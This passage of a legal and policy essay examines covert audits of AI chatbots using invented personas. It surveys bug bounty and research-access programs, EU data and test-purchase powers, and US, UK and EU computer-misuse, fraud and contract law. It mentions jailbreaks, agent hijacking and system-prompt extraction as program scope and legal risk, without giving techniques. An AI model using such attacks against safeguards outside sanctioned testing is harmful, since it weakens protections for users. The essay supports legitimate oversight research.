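Anthropic runs its public bug bounty on HackerOne but wrote its own terms for protecting testers. Its May 2026 policy still gives Anthropic "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester acted in good faith, two years after Longpre and colleagues objected to that phrase. Testers must open their accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne username to their requests, which makes them easy to recognize. They must also wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone else about a flaw. The program excludes harmful answers, false answers and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), though Anthropic provides a separate email address for reporting them.

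Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks in a narrower program, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, which offered up to $25,000 for a method that consistently defeated a new set of filters. The filters were not yet public, so the results could not show what customers were getting at the time.

OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. The program accepts, for example, reports of AI agents that an attacker's text can hijack, if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks but considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A parental alert that never arrives might qualify. A measurement, such as the share of prompts that draw harmful answers, would be harder to submit because it has no single fix.

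One of the rules comes close to permitting sock puppets. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that any account used as the victim of an attack must be a test account the researcher owns. This protects strangers from harm, but it does not permit the researcher to register as a child. OpenAI's separate bounty for biological risks does more to identify testers. Applicants are asked for their name and affiliation, and those accepted sign a nondisclosure agreement.

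Both companies also give researchers free API credits. OpenAI grants up to $1,000, and its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* explains that the company checks the legitimacy of applicants and their institutions. OpenAI's usage policies still apply, and researchers who lose access can appeal. Anthropic's science program also limits its credits to the API and grants no exemption from the company's usage policy. Researchers can use these credits to study a model cheaply, but not to study the consumer app.

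Anthropic adjusts its safeguards for some approved users, and its *Usage Policy* mentions verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. An auditor who joined one would encounter different safeguards than an ordinary customer would.

Google's early bounty rules for AI also concentrated on security. For example, Google (2023) accepted attacks that extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. In October 2025 Google opened a separate reward program for AI flaws. It excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's content, which Google asks people to report through the feedback buttons in its products.

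None of the three companies' published program descriptions gives general permission to test under an invented identity. An auditor could still try to negotiate permission for a fixed number of sock puppets over several months, with a third party keeping a list of the accounts. If the company refused, the case for concealing the audit from it would be stronger.

### Data access under the Digital Services Act

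In the European Union, researchers can ask some companies for data that no test account would reveal. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so researchers cannot yet use the DSA to request data from it.

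Article 40(4) of the act lets vetted researchers request data from a company. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator checks the application and sends the request to the company, which can ask for changes if the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include harm to minors and to mental well-being, or the company's measures against them. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using this access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

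For a teen-safety audit, the most valuable data might be how many conversations OpenAI's software flagged and how many of those led to a parental alert. A few sock puppets cannot establish such a rate for real families. But OpenAI may not have to provide this data, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, though the Commission has not settled the question.

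Article 40(12) requires no vetting by a regulator and is open to nonprofits, but it covers only data that anyone can see on the service. This works well for social media posts. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. A chatbot's replies are mostly private, so the article gives an auditor little to collect, and it grants no right to create invented users.

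### What European authorities can do

The EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 92 it may do so to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether a company complies with the act when the documents the company supplied are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

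These evaluators can examine a model in much more depth than an outside auditor can. However, the company knows about the evaluation, and Article 92 concerns the model, while many failures arise in the product around it. Private auditors cannot start an evaluation, but they can send evidence to the act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts whose formal alerts can prompt one.

Consumer authorities have a power that is much closer to a sock-puppet audit. Article 9 of Regulation 2017/2394, on cooperation between these authorities, requires every EU country to let them buy goods and services as test purchases, "where necessary, under a cover identity". They may then inspect, observe, study or test what they bought to detect violations and obtain evidence. The regulation covers breaches of EU consumer law that cross national borders, including misleading advertising. If a company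 advertised parental alerts, an authority could subscribe under an invented name to check whether they work. It is uncertain whether the power extends to free accounts, which fit the word "purchase" less well than paid subscriptions do.

The EU has therefore accepted that inspectors sometimes need to use a false identity, but it gave this power only to public authorities. A nonprofit cannot rely on the regulation to defend its own sock puppets. It can, however, take a small set of results to an authority and ask the authority to repeat the test, much as Pennsylvania's investigator gathered the state's own evidence about Character.AI.

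### The routes compared

| Route | Who may use it | Does the company know? | What the tester can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluation | Organizations the company chooses | Yes | Whatever the company opens, sometimes including unreleased models |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules; applicants the company selects for some programs | At Anthropic, from the account's email address; elsewhere, at the latest when the report arrives | Mostly single flaws that the tester can reproduce |
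| HackerOne's AI statement | Anyone, if the company has adopted it | When the tester reports, or earlier if the program requires it | The systems that the program includes |
| Research credits | Researchers the company approves | Yes | The model through the API, without the consumer product |
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers; for ChatGPT, from January 2027 | Yes | Internal data on systemic risks, perhaps only for ChatGPT's search function |
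| DSA, Article 40(12) | Researchers, including those at nonprofits; for ChatGPT, from January 2027 | Usually | Public data, which includes few chatbot replies |
| AI Act evaluation | The European Commission and its experts | Yes | The model, possibly with its source code |
| Test purchase under a cover identity | EU consumer authorities | No | The product as a customer gets it |
| Covert audit without permission | Anyone, at their own legal risk | No, unless it detects the test | The product as a customer gets it |

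## Computer-misuse, fraud and false-identity law

An auditor who works without the company's permission needs to know whether the audit is a crime. In the United States, opening a fake account on a public chatbot and asking it questions is probably not a federal crime by itself, even if the company's terms forbid it. The law is less settled than that answer may suggest, and the risk rises sharply for an auditor who returns after the company has told them to stay away, or who shows a forged identity document. (The company may also be able to sue for breach of contract, which is a separate question.)

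### Two phrases in the CFAA

The main federal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its broadest provision punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. It covers any computer that affects interstate commerce, which includes every chatbot company's servers. Companies can also sue under the CFAA, and because courts read its wording the same way in civil and criminal cases, a ruling in a dispute between two businesses can change what prosecutors may charge.

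"Without authorization" applies mainly to outsiders, such as a stranger who guesses a customer's password and reads her chats. "Exceeds authorized access" applies to insiders, such as an employee who may open the billing records and uses that access to get into the engineering files. A sock-puppet auditor fits neither description well, because they log in to their own account but got it by making a false statement that the contract prohibits. Whether this is a crime depends on whether a contract can withhold "authorization".

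Federal prosecutors once argued that breaching a website's terms of service could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2008 a Los Angeles jury convicted Lori Drew of misdemeanors under the act for her part in a fake MySpace profile of a teenage boy, which was used to befriend a 13-year-old girl who later killed herself. The judge threw out the convictions in 2009 because a law that made every breach of a website's terms a crime would be unconstitutionally vague. The theory failed even in a case with such a terrible outcome, so it should be hard to use against a researcher who deceives only a chatbot.

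### Sandvig v. Barr

The most important case for auditors began in 2016, when four researchers and a news publisher challenged the CFAA before anyone had charged them. In 2018 the judge, John Bates, allowed only the free-speech claim of two of the researchers, Wilson and Mislove, to continue. They planned to audit hiring websites by comparing where the sites ranked invented candidates for invented jobs, to see whether race, gender or age affected the rankings. They named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as likely targets.

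The two researchers would label the fake postings and pay any fees, and they testified that they had designed the work to have almost no effect on the sites. They admitted that it would break the sites' terms against false information and fake accounts. The government replied that they had no reason to fear prosecution. But the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section testified that a prosecution was not "impossible", though he did not expect one. Bates found the threat credible.

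In March 2020 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the plan would not violate either part of the CFAA. Bates held that a person accesses a computer without authorization only by getting around an "authentication gate", such as a password check, that confirms the user has a right to the information. Wilson and Mislove would use passwords they had created for their own test accounts, so they would not get around such a gate.

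Bates gave several reasons for not treating a website's terms as a gate. Terms are long, they change, and few people read them, so they give poor warning of a crime. Treating them as a gate would also in effect let companies write criminal law, turning "each webmaster into his own legislature". And under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. He applied much the same reasoning to "exceeds authorized access".

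Bates left open two questions that matter to auditors. Nobody had sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter, so he did not decide whether one would end their authorization. He also did not decide whether using real-world business credentials would break the law. Wilson had once used borrowed business information to pass a check on the site CareerBuilder, but both researchers promised not to use such credentials in future.

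Bates decided that the CFAA did not cover the researchers' plan, so he dismissed the case as moot without ruling on their claim that the Constitution protected them from prosecution. He issued no injunction that would stop the Justice Department from charging another auditor. A defense lawyer can cite *Sandvig* as a careful analysis of nearly identical facts, but a trial court's opinion does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, and they could disagree with it.

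### Van Buren and the question it left open

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA for the whole country a year later. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) summarizes the 6–3 decision, which held that people do not violate the CFAA by misusing information they were authorized to obtain. They violate it only if they enter a part of the computer that is off limits to them.

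Justice Amy Coney Barrett compared this to gates that are either up or down, meaning that a person either can or cannot access the system, or a given area within it. But in a footnote quoted by the Cato Institute, she declined to say whether only technology can close a gate or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" also can.

The open question could matter to a sock-puppet audit. Suppose an auditor gives a false birth date to a chatbot whose terms read, "People who give a false birth date may not use this service." If only technology counts, the sentence has no effect under the CFAA, because the sign-up page let the auditor in. If contracts count, a prosecutor could argue that the gate was down. Other parts of the opinion make the second reading less likely. Barrett objected that the government's theory would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity",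 and people often lie about their age online. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) also cites the opinion's next footnote, where the test is whether a user's credentials get them past the gate.

In the hiQ case, the data company hiQ Labs collected information from public LinkedIn profiles and continued after LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022, after *Van Buren*. It reasoned that Congress had aimed the CFAA at something like breaking and entering, and that nobody needs authorization to view a page that is open to everyone. Both rulings came at a preliminary stage of the case.

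This reasoning helps an auditor who tests a chatbot that answers without a login. It helps much less with testing features that require an account, such as parental alerts or memory. When hiQ settled with LinkedIn in December 2022, it conceded that LinkedIn could establish CFAA liability over fake accounts that had reached password-protected pages. The concession binds nobody else, but a chatbot company's lawyers would cite it.

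### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its definition of good faith closely resembles the one in HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research. But the department's policy covers only security flaws, and a chatbot's giving worse answers to Black users may not count as one.

The department's announcement also listed conduct that would not by itself justify charges, including "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites". This closely matches Wilson and Mislove's plan, and there seems to be no reason to treat a chatbot differently. The department also ruled out charges based only on a breach of a public website's terms.

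The department can withdraw the policy, defendants cannot enforce it in court, and it does not bind state prosecutors or companies. Under the policy, a clear cease-and-desist letter ends a person's authorization once they have received and understood it.

### Four acts an auditor might commit

Giving a false birth date is the least risky under the CFAA. A form that accepts any date does not authenticate users, so entering a false one does not bypass an access control. An adult who poses as a 13-year-old also usually gets a more restricted version of the product.

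Opening many accounts carries much the same risk as opening one if the auditor uses the ordinary sign-up page each time. The risk grows if the auditor defeats technical barriers to do so. In 2010 a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss CFAA charges against ticket sellers who had used "hacks" and "backdoors" so that automated programs could buy tickets. An auditor who writes software to defeat a limit on new accounts would look more like those sellers than like Wilson and Mislove. Opening many accounts to avoid paying for a subscription could also support a fraud claim.

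Returning to a site after a ban or a cease-and-desist letter is much riskier. The leading case is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (Ninth Circuit, 2016), in which Power Ventures entered Facebook accounts with the users' permission. As the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains, the court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access anyway, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter violated the CFAA. In the same opinion, the court said that breaking a site's terms of use "without more" was not enough to violate the Act.

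The ACLU argues that a letter should not have this power, since a company could use it to turn unwelcome research into a crime. The objection is serious, but *Power Ventures* is still the law in the states where several of the largest AI companies are based. The effect of an automated ban is less clear, because a notice to "Emma, 13" closes one account and the company may not know who was behind it. A letter to the auditor's organization is much clearer notice. An auditor who receives one should stop using all the accounts and call a lawyer.

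Passing an identity check with false documents raises problems that the other acts do not. A check that compares a face with a passport is much closer to Bates's authentication gate than a form that asks for a birth date. Separate federal laws punish making or using false identity documents, whether or not the computer access was authorized.

Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) explain in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that they had planned to test commercial age checks by having participants wear simple disguises and present various ID cards. They took care to avoid unauthorized access to any system, but found that anti-fraud law was the bigger obstacle, partly because of the IDs. They also describe a case in which activists used fake IDs to enter a Planned Parenthood conference. In 2019 a federal court allowed a racketeering claim over those IDs to go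 ahead. An appeals court in Boston had earlier required a fake to be good enough to deceive an ordinary person, but the 2019 court did not require any particular quality, so an obviously bad forgery is not safe everywhere.

Auditors can sometimes study such checks lawfully. Xiao and colleagues suggest building a closed copy of the system that reports only whether it would have let the person in. In an audit of the deployed product, an adult volunteer can pass the check with their own ID, but the auditor then gives up the invented identity.

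### AI agents and Amazon v. Perplexity

Courts decided most of these cases before AI agents could operate someone's account. The first major test was Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that its use broke Amazon's terms. Perplexity refused to stop after a cease-and-desist letter, and in March 2026 a district court ordered it to keep the assistant out of users' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge considered Amazon's refusal to allow access decisive, even where users had given permission.

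On August 4 the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not matter whether Amazon had authorized Perplexity. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

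For a covert audit, the decision affects who is responsible more than what is allowed. If an auditor uses a commercial AI agent to play a persona, the same reasoning would treat the auditor, not the agent's developer, as the one accessing the chatbot. An auditing firm that runs the agents on its own servers and chooses their tasks could not easily shift responsibility to its customers. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a software provider does for its users, though there is no clear line yet for how much is too much.

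The ruling did not decide when a user's own access is unauthorized. It distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it, and a footnote preserved Amazon's ability to regulate its users through its terms. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against the users themselves. The judges seemed uneasy about that prospect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, quotes their concern that Amazon's theory "could expose users themselves to criminal liability." This is encouraging for auditors, but it does not make ignoring a cease-and-desist letter safe.

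### How fraud law can reach an auditor

An audit that complies with the CFAA can still involve deception, and fraud law has no settled exception for research. Wire fraud is the broadest federal offense. According to Xiao and colleagues, a prosecutor must show a material deception, an intent to defraud, an interstate electronic communication, and a scheme that would have cost the victim money or property if it had succeeded.

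A teen-safety audit may well meet two of these. A false birth date is probably material, because the company treats teenagers differently, and the messages travel over the internet. The defense would have to rest on intent and property. An auditor who opens a free account and receives the replies any teenager could get has not obviously taken anyone's property.

But the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that "property" can include confidential business information. In that case, a journalist had leaked his newspaper's stories to investors before publication. An auditor who tricks a chatbot into revealing its secret system prompt therefore takes a greater risk than one who asks about diets. Lying to get free credits or a student discount is also riskier, because these have a clear monetary value. Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to pay the normal price for any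 paid system.

Paying for a subscription now gives an auditor less protection against a fraud charge than it once seemed to. Appeals courts disagreed about whether a victim who gets everything the deal promised can still be a victim of fraud until May 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Kousisis v. United States*. It held that a person can commit wire fraud by obtaining money or property through a material lie, even without meaning to cause the victim a net loss. A prosecutor could now argue that the company would never have sold the subscription to someone it knew was a tester, but would still have to show that the auditor was after the company's money or property.

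An audit's purpose can help defend it against a fraud claim. In *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), television reporters sent people with hidden cameras into an eye clinic as patients. The appeals court rejected the clinic's fraud claim, partly because the only scheme was "to expose publicly any bad practices" that the team found. An auditor who plans from the start to publish, and has written this down, can make the same argument. Meta would find it harder to defend its tests of rival chatbots this way, since it kept the results to itself. But *Desnick* was a civil case, and courts have not treated undercover reporters consistently.

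Prosecutors charged the activist Aaron Swartz with wire fraud as well as CFAA violations after he downloaded academic articles in bulk from the database JSTOR. They treated his changes to his computer's network addresses as part of the fraud. Swartz died before trial, so no court ruled on that theory. An auditor who routes each persona through a different city's internet connection also changes the network address that the audited system sees, though for a different reason.

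States have their own fraud and computer-crime laws. California's computer law is broader than the CFAA, and the state also makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online to harm, threaten or defraud someone. This is another reason to check that a persona's name and photograph do not belong to a real person.

Xiao and colleagues worry most about officials who dislike the research. In 2021 Missouri's governor threatened criminal action against someone who had found and disclosed that a state website was leaking private data. Xiao and colleagues suggest that officials in a state with a mandatory age-check law might likewise be tempted to prosecute researchers who question whether the checks work. Even a weak case could be very damaging. A tenured professor might be able to fight one, but a graduate student on a visa might have to leave the country after a fraud conviction. Many academics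 assume that their ethics board has also checked the legal risks, so a research team should consult a lawyer separately.

### Laws against lying to get in

Auditors can also look to the "ag-gag" cases for guidance. Several farming states passed laws against undercover investigations after activists got into farms and slaughterhouses and filmed animal cruelty. Some of these laws made it a crime to lie to get in.

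The challenges rely on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honors. The government cannot punish a lie just because it is false, though it can still punish fraud. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), the Ninth Circuit applied this to Idaho's law and struck down the ban on lying to enter a farm, because such a lie may harm nobody. The court gave the example of a teenager who books a table at a sought-after restaurant in his famous mother's name. It upheld the ban on lying to get a job, because a job gives the liar something of value.

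The Eighth Circuit, which covers Iowa, reached nearly the opposite result in 2021. It upheld Iowa's ban on lying to gain access to a farm, because even a harmless trespass violates the owner's rights. It struck down the ban on lying in job applications because that ban also covered lies that made no difference to the hiring decision.

A chatbot that anyone can join seems more like the restaurant than the farm, so I expect the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to favor a sock puppet. An auditor who lied to get a job on a company's safety team would be in a weaker position. In an earlier ruling in *Sandvig*, Bates also recognized a First Amendment interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities to target websites". But none of these cases gives testers a general right to lie, and a court can still enforce ordinary fraud or trespass law against them.

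### The United Kingdom and the European Union

An audit can fall under several countries' laws at once. CCDH's test of ChatGPT, for instance, used accounts in four countries.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer with intent to access programs or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Access is unauthorized if the person lacks the consent of whoever is entitled to control it. A company could argue that it consents only to users who give their true age, and an auditor who has read the terms could hardly claim not to know about them. The auditor could answer that the company gave an account to anyone who filled in the form. The act has no public-interest defense. Fraud is a smaller risk when the product tested is free, because the Fraud Act 2006 requires an intention to gain, or to cause a loss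 of, money or other property.

Security researchers have campaigned for years for a defense to the 1990 act. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one for people who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. Such a defense would protect someone who discovers that strangers can read a teenager's chats, but it might not cover measuring how often a chatbot gives a teenager dieting advice, because that may not count as finding a vulnerability.

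EU law is clearer about terms of service. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalize intentional, unauthorized access to a computer system when the offender breaches a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its preamble states that violating a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that is the only reason the access was unauthorized. The preamble does not bind courts, and each country has its own statute, so an auditor still has to check national law.

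Portugal went further in December 2025 and exempted some security research from its cybercrime law. Researchers must look only for vulnerabilities they did not create, seek no profit beyond their normal pay, and do no more than the work requires. They must promptly report what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority. Within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed, they must delete any data they obtained. The exemption does not allow phishing or social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). A persona that talks only to software might not count as social engineering, but one that writes to the company's support staff probably would.

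## Breach of terms of service, account bans and company lawsuits

A company can respond to a covert audit even if the auditor has committed no crime. The quickest response is to close the auditor's accounts, which it can do without going to court. It can also send a cease-and-desist letter, which makes any later login riskier under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Or it can sue for breach of contract and for the business it lost when the results came out. US courts have often refused to award damages for lost business when the published report was true, but a lawsuit can exhaust a small nonprofit's resources long before a judge reaches that question.

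### What chatbot users agree to

Signing up as an invented person usually breaches the terms of service. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 require "accurate and complete information" to open an account, and Google's general terms of May 2024 list "creating fake accounts" as an example of deceptive use.

A service's minimum age affects what a teenage persona can test. OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, accept users from 13 with a parent's permission. Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025 require users to be at least 18, so a 13-year-old persona mainly tests whether Anthropic notices a child who has claimed to be an adult. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, so the same persona would mostly test whether that ban works.

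Anthropic bars access to its consumer service by "automated or non-human means" without permission, and OpenAI forbids users from automatically extracting the chatbot's output. Testers can avoid breaking these rules by typing the messages and copying the replies by hand, which is another reason to keep an audit small. Anthropic's usage policy also forbids opening several accounts to avoid detection or get around its safeguards. A matched comparison needs several accounts for a different purpose, but the company may not distinguish that purpose from the forbidden ones.

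The companies are strictest about attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its "safety mitigations". Google bans jailbreaking "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs", and xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 requires the company's "official blessing" for such attempts. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 lets the company decide when to make exceptions on scientific and educational grounds. Companies revise these documents often, so an auditor should save a dated copy of the versions they accepted for each account.

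It is less clear whether such terms bind someone who never logs in. Meta sued Bright Data, a company that collects and sells public web data, for scraping Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Bright Data on the contract claim because he read Meta's terms as covering people's use of their accounts, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta dropped the case the next month. X lost a scraping suit that May, partly on copyright grounds, according to Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024).

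The Meta ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, and another company could write broader ones. Like the hiQ rulings, it gives little protection to an auditor who needs an account.

### Account bans

A company can do a lot to disrupt research without suing anyone. For example, researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory released a browser extension that let volunteers share the political ads they saw on Facebook. Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020, but they continued. On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts and cut off their access to its ad archive and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts.

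Facebook argued that the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and cited its privacy obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied that the order did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. By then the ban had interrupted the team's work on vaccine misinformation and cut off other researchers and journalists who relied on the team's access.

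A sock-puppet auditor gives the company a simpler reason for a ban than the Ad Observatory did, because the Ad Observatory worked with real users who had agreed to take part. If the same team also studies models through the API, it could lose its API access along with its audit accounts. It should therefore finish any work that depends on the company's goodwill before revealing the audit.

Suing to get an account back is unlikely to work. When Meta canceled a Canadian news site's Facebook account, the site sued for breach of contract. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that the Ninth Circuit sided with Meta because the company had acted as a publisher, a role that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields from such claims. A chatbot company that closes a private account is less clearly acting as a publisher, but an auditor who broke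 the contract first would have a weak case anyway.

### Damages for the lie and for the report

In 1992 two ABC television reporters used false résumés to get jobs at Food Lion supermarkets, where they secretly filmed how the staff handled meat. After the broadcast, Food Lion sued over how the reporters had got in, not for libel, and a jury awarded it more than $5.5 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $315,000. In 1999 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states, reduced the total to $2, one dollar for trespass and one for the reporters' disloyalty as employees.

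In *Food Lion v. ABC*, the court allowed Food Lion to recover for harm from the deception, but there was hardly any. To recover the sales and goodwill it lost because people watched the broadcast, Food Lion would have had to meet the First Amendment standard for libel by proving that ABC had said something false and had either known it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

In a teen-safety audit, the auditor's false birth date may use up a little of the company's computing and a few hours of its reviewers' time. The company might lose far more if parents read a true report and cancel their subscriptions, but they would be reacting to the chatbot's answers, not the false birth date.

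However, the First Amendment does not excuse every broken promise. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a political consultant sue newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then printed his name. He lost his job and eventually won $200,000. The Fourth Circuit distinguished his case because he had not sought damages for harm to his reputation.

Damages unrelated to publication can be large. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an award of several hundred thousand dollars against the activists who used fake IDs to enter Planned Parenthood conferences. The award covered the cost of investigating the infiltration and improving security, which Planned Parenthood could have incurred even if the activists had never released their videos. An AI company could likewise try to make an auditor pay for the time its staff spent tracing fake accounts.

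### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

X sued CCDH in July 2023, before the nonprofit's tests of ChatGPT. CCDH had published reports on hate speech on X and used a program to collect posts for one of them. X claimed that this scraping breached its terms. It also claimed that CCDH had violated the CFAA by using another organization's login to Brandwatch, a commercial tool for analyzing posts. X sought tens of millions of dollars, mainly for lost advertising, but did not sue for libel.

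On March 25, 2024, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, concluding that it "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (KTVZ, *Judge tosses Elon Musk’s case against hate speech watchdog in excoriating rebuke*). He applied California's law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which use the cost of litigation to silence critics, and did not let X amend its complaint (Fortune, 2024).

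Breyer's reasoning on damages resembled that in *Food Lion*. X had lost money because advertisers reacted to CCDH's reports, not because a program had copied some posts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University that supported CCDH, Breyer ruled that X could not use an anti-scraping term to avoid the high standard for defamation claims. Contract law generally limits damages to losses the parties could have foreseen, and at a hearing Breyer had also doubted that X's losses were foreseeable when CCDH accepted the terms in 2019.

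The Ninth Circuit heard X's appeal on September 30, 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned the contract damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. Judges' questions do not always predict their rulings. In early December, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* still listed the case as awaiting a decision.

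The CCDH case concerns scraping and a borrowed login rather than invented personas, so a ruling for CCDH probably would not settle what a company can recover for a false identity. A chatbot auditor could still cite it against a claim for lost revenue. Companies can also set the damages for a breach in advance. In November 2024, X added a charge of $15,000 for every million posts that a user views or accesses in a day in breach of its terms. Courts can refuse to enforce such a charge if it works as a penalty.

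### X's suits against Media Matters

A report can mislead even if every screenshot in it is real. X accused Media Matters for America, a left-leaning watchdog group, of this after the group reported on November 16, 2023 that X had placed ads for Apple, IBM, Oracle and other brands next to pro-Nazi posts. X sued in Texas four days later and also sued in Ireland and Singapore.

X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2023) uses the company's internal records to describe the test account. The account was more than 30 days old, so X's ad filter for new users no longer applied. It followed only 30 accounts, all either extremists or big brands. X says the tester then scrolled and refreshed so often that the account received 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as a typical user's. It also says the test account was the only one, among more than 500 million users, that saw the ads for IBM, Comcast and Oracle beside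 the posts in question. According to X, the tester's report mentioned none of this, and all but one of the featured companies stopped advertising.

An honest auditor might have good reasons to set up an account this way, because finding a rare failure takes many attempts and testing whether ads can appear beside extremist posts requires an account that sees such posts. But readers could take the headline's claim that X "has been placing ads" next to the posts to mean that this happened often. The test showed that ads could appear there but provided very little evidence of how often they did.

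X's three claims in Texas were business disparagement, interference with its advertising contracts and interference with future business. None was for breach of its terms, so the dispute is mainly about what Media Matters published. In August 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case. According to Scarcella's *Media Matters must face X's lawsuit over report about ads*, the judge rejected the group's argument that it could not be liable for truthful reporting. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so O'Connor did not find that the report was misleading.

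A chatbot auditor who regenerates a reply 40 times and publishes only the worst one could face a similar accusation. Reporting the number of attempts beside the example would make the accusation much harder to support.

Media Matters also missed a chance to move to a better court by defending itself in Ireland for more than a year before invoking X's terms, which required users to bring disputes in San Francisco. MediaPost's *Media Matters Must Face Musk Suit In Ireland, Court Rules* reports that a California judge ordered X to stop the Irish suit despite the delay, remarking that the group's first lawyers seemed to have "simply missed this issue."

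On December 19, 2025, the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in *Media Matters for America v. X Corp* (2025) because the group had waited too long and so waived any right to use the clause. The decision is not binding precedent and does not address whether the report was misleading. O'Connor had already refused to move the Texas case to California, also because of waiver, according to Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*. An auditor who is sued should therefore have a lawyer check at once where the company's terms require disputes to be heard.

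### Should courts enforce these terms against researchers?

US courts can refuse to enforce a contract term if a public policy against it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The Knight Institute, the ACLU and EFF argued in the CCDH case that courts should refuse on this ground to enforce terms used to shut down public-interest research. Users cannot negotiate the terms, and if courts enforced them, a company with hundreds of millions of customers could decide who may study it. The argument is especially strong when an audit looks for illegal conduct, such as a leasing bot turning away voucher holders.

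But courts would then have to decide which research serves the public, and almost every defendant would say theirs did. Meta could have called its tests of rival chatbots child-safety research. Terms of service can also protect other users. An academic used a personality quiz to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users and passed it to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Facebook's rules forbade him to share it.

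The privacy objection is much weaker for a sock puppet's own chats, which need not contain anyone else's data. A more modest solution than declaring the terms unenforceable is for courts to let a company close the accounts and recover what the deception cost it, but not the revenue it loses because of a true report. This seems the better general rule, because a judge would then have to decide whether the report was true, which courts do regularly, and not whether the research was worthwhile.

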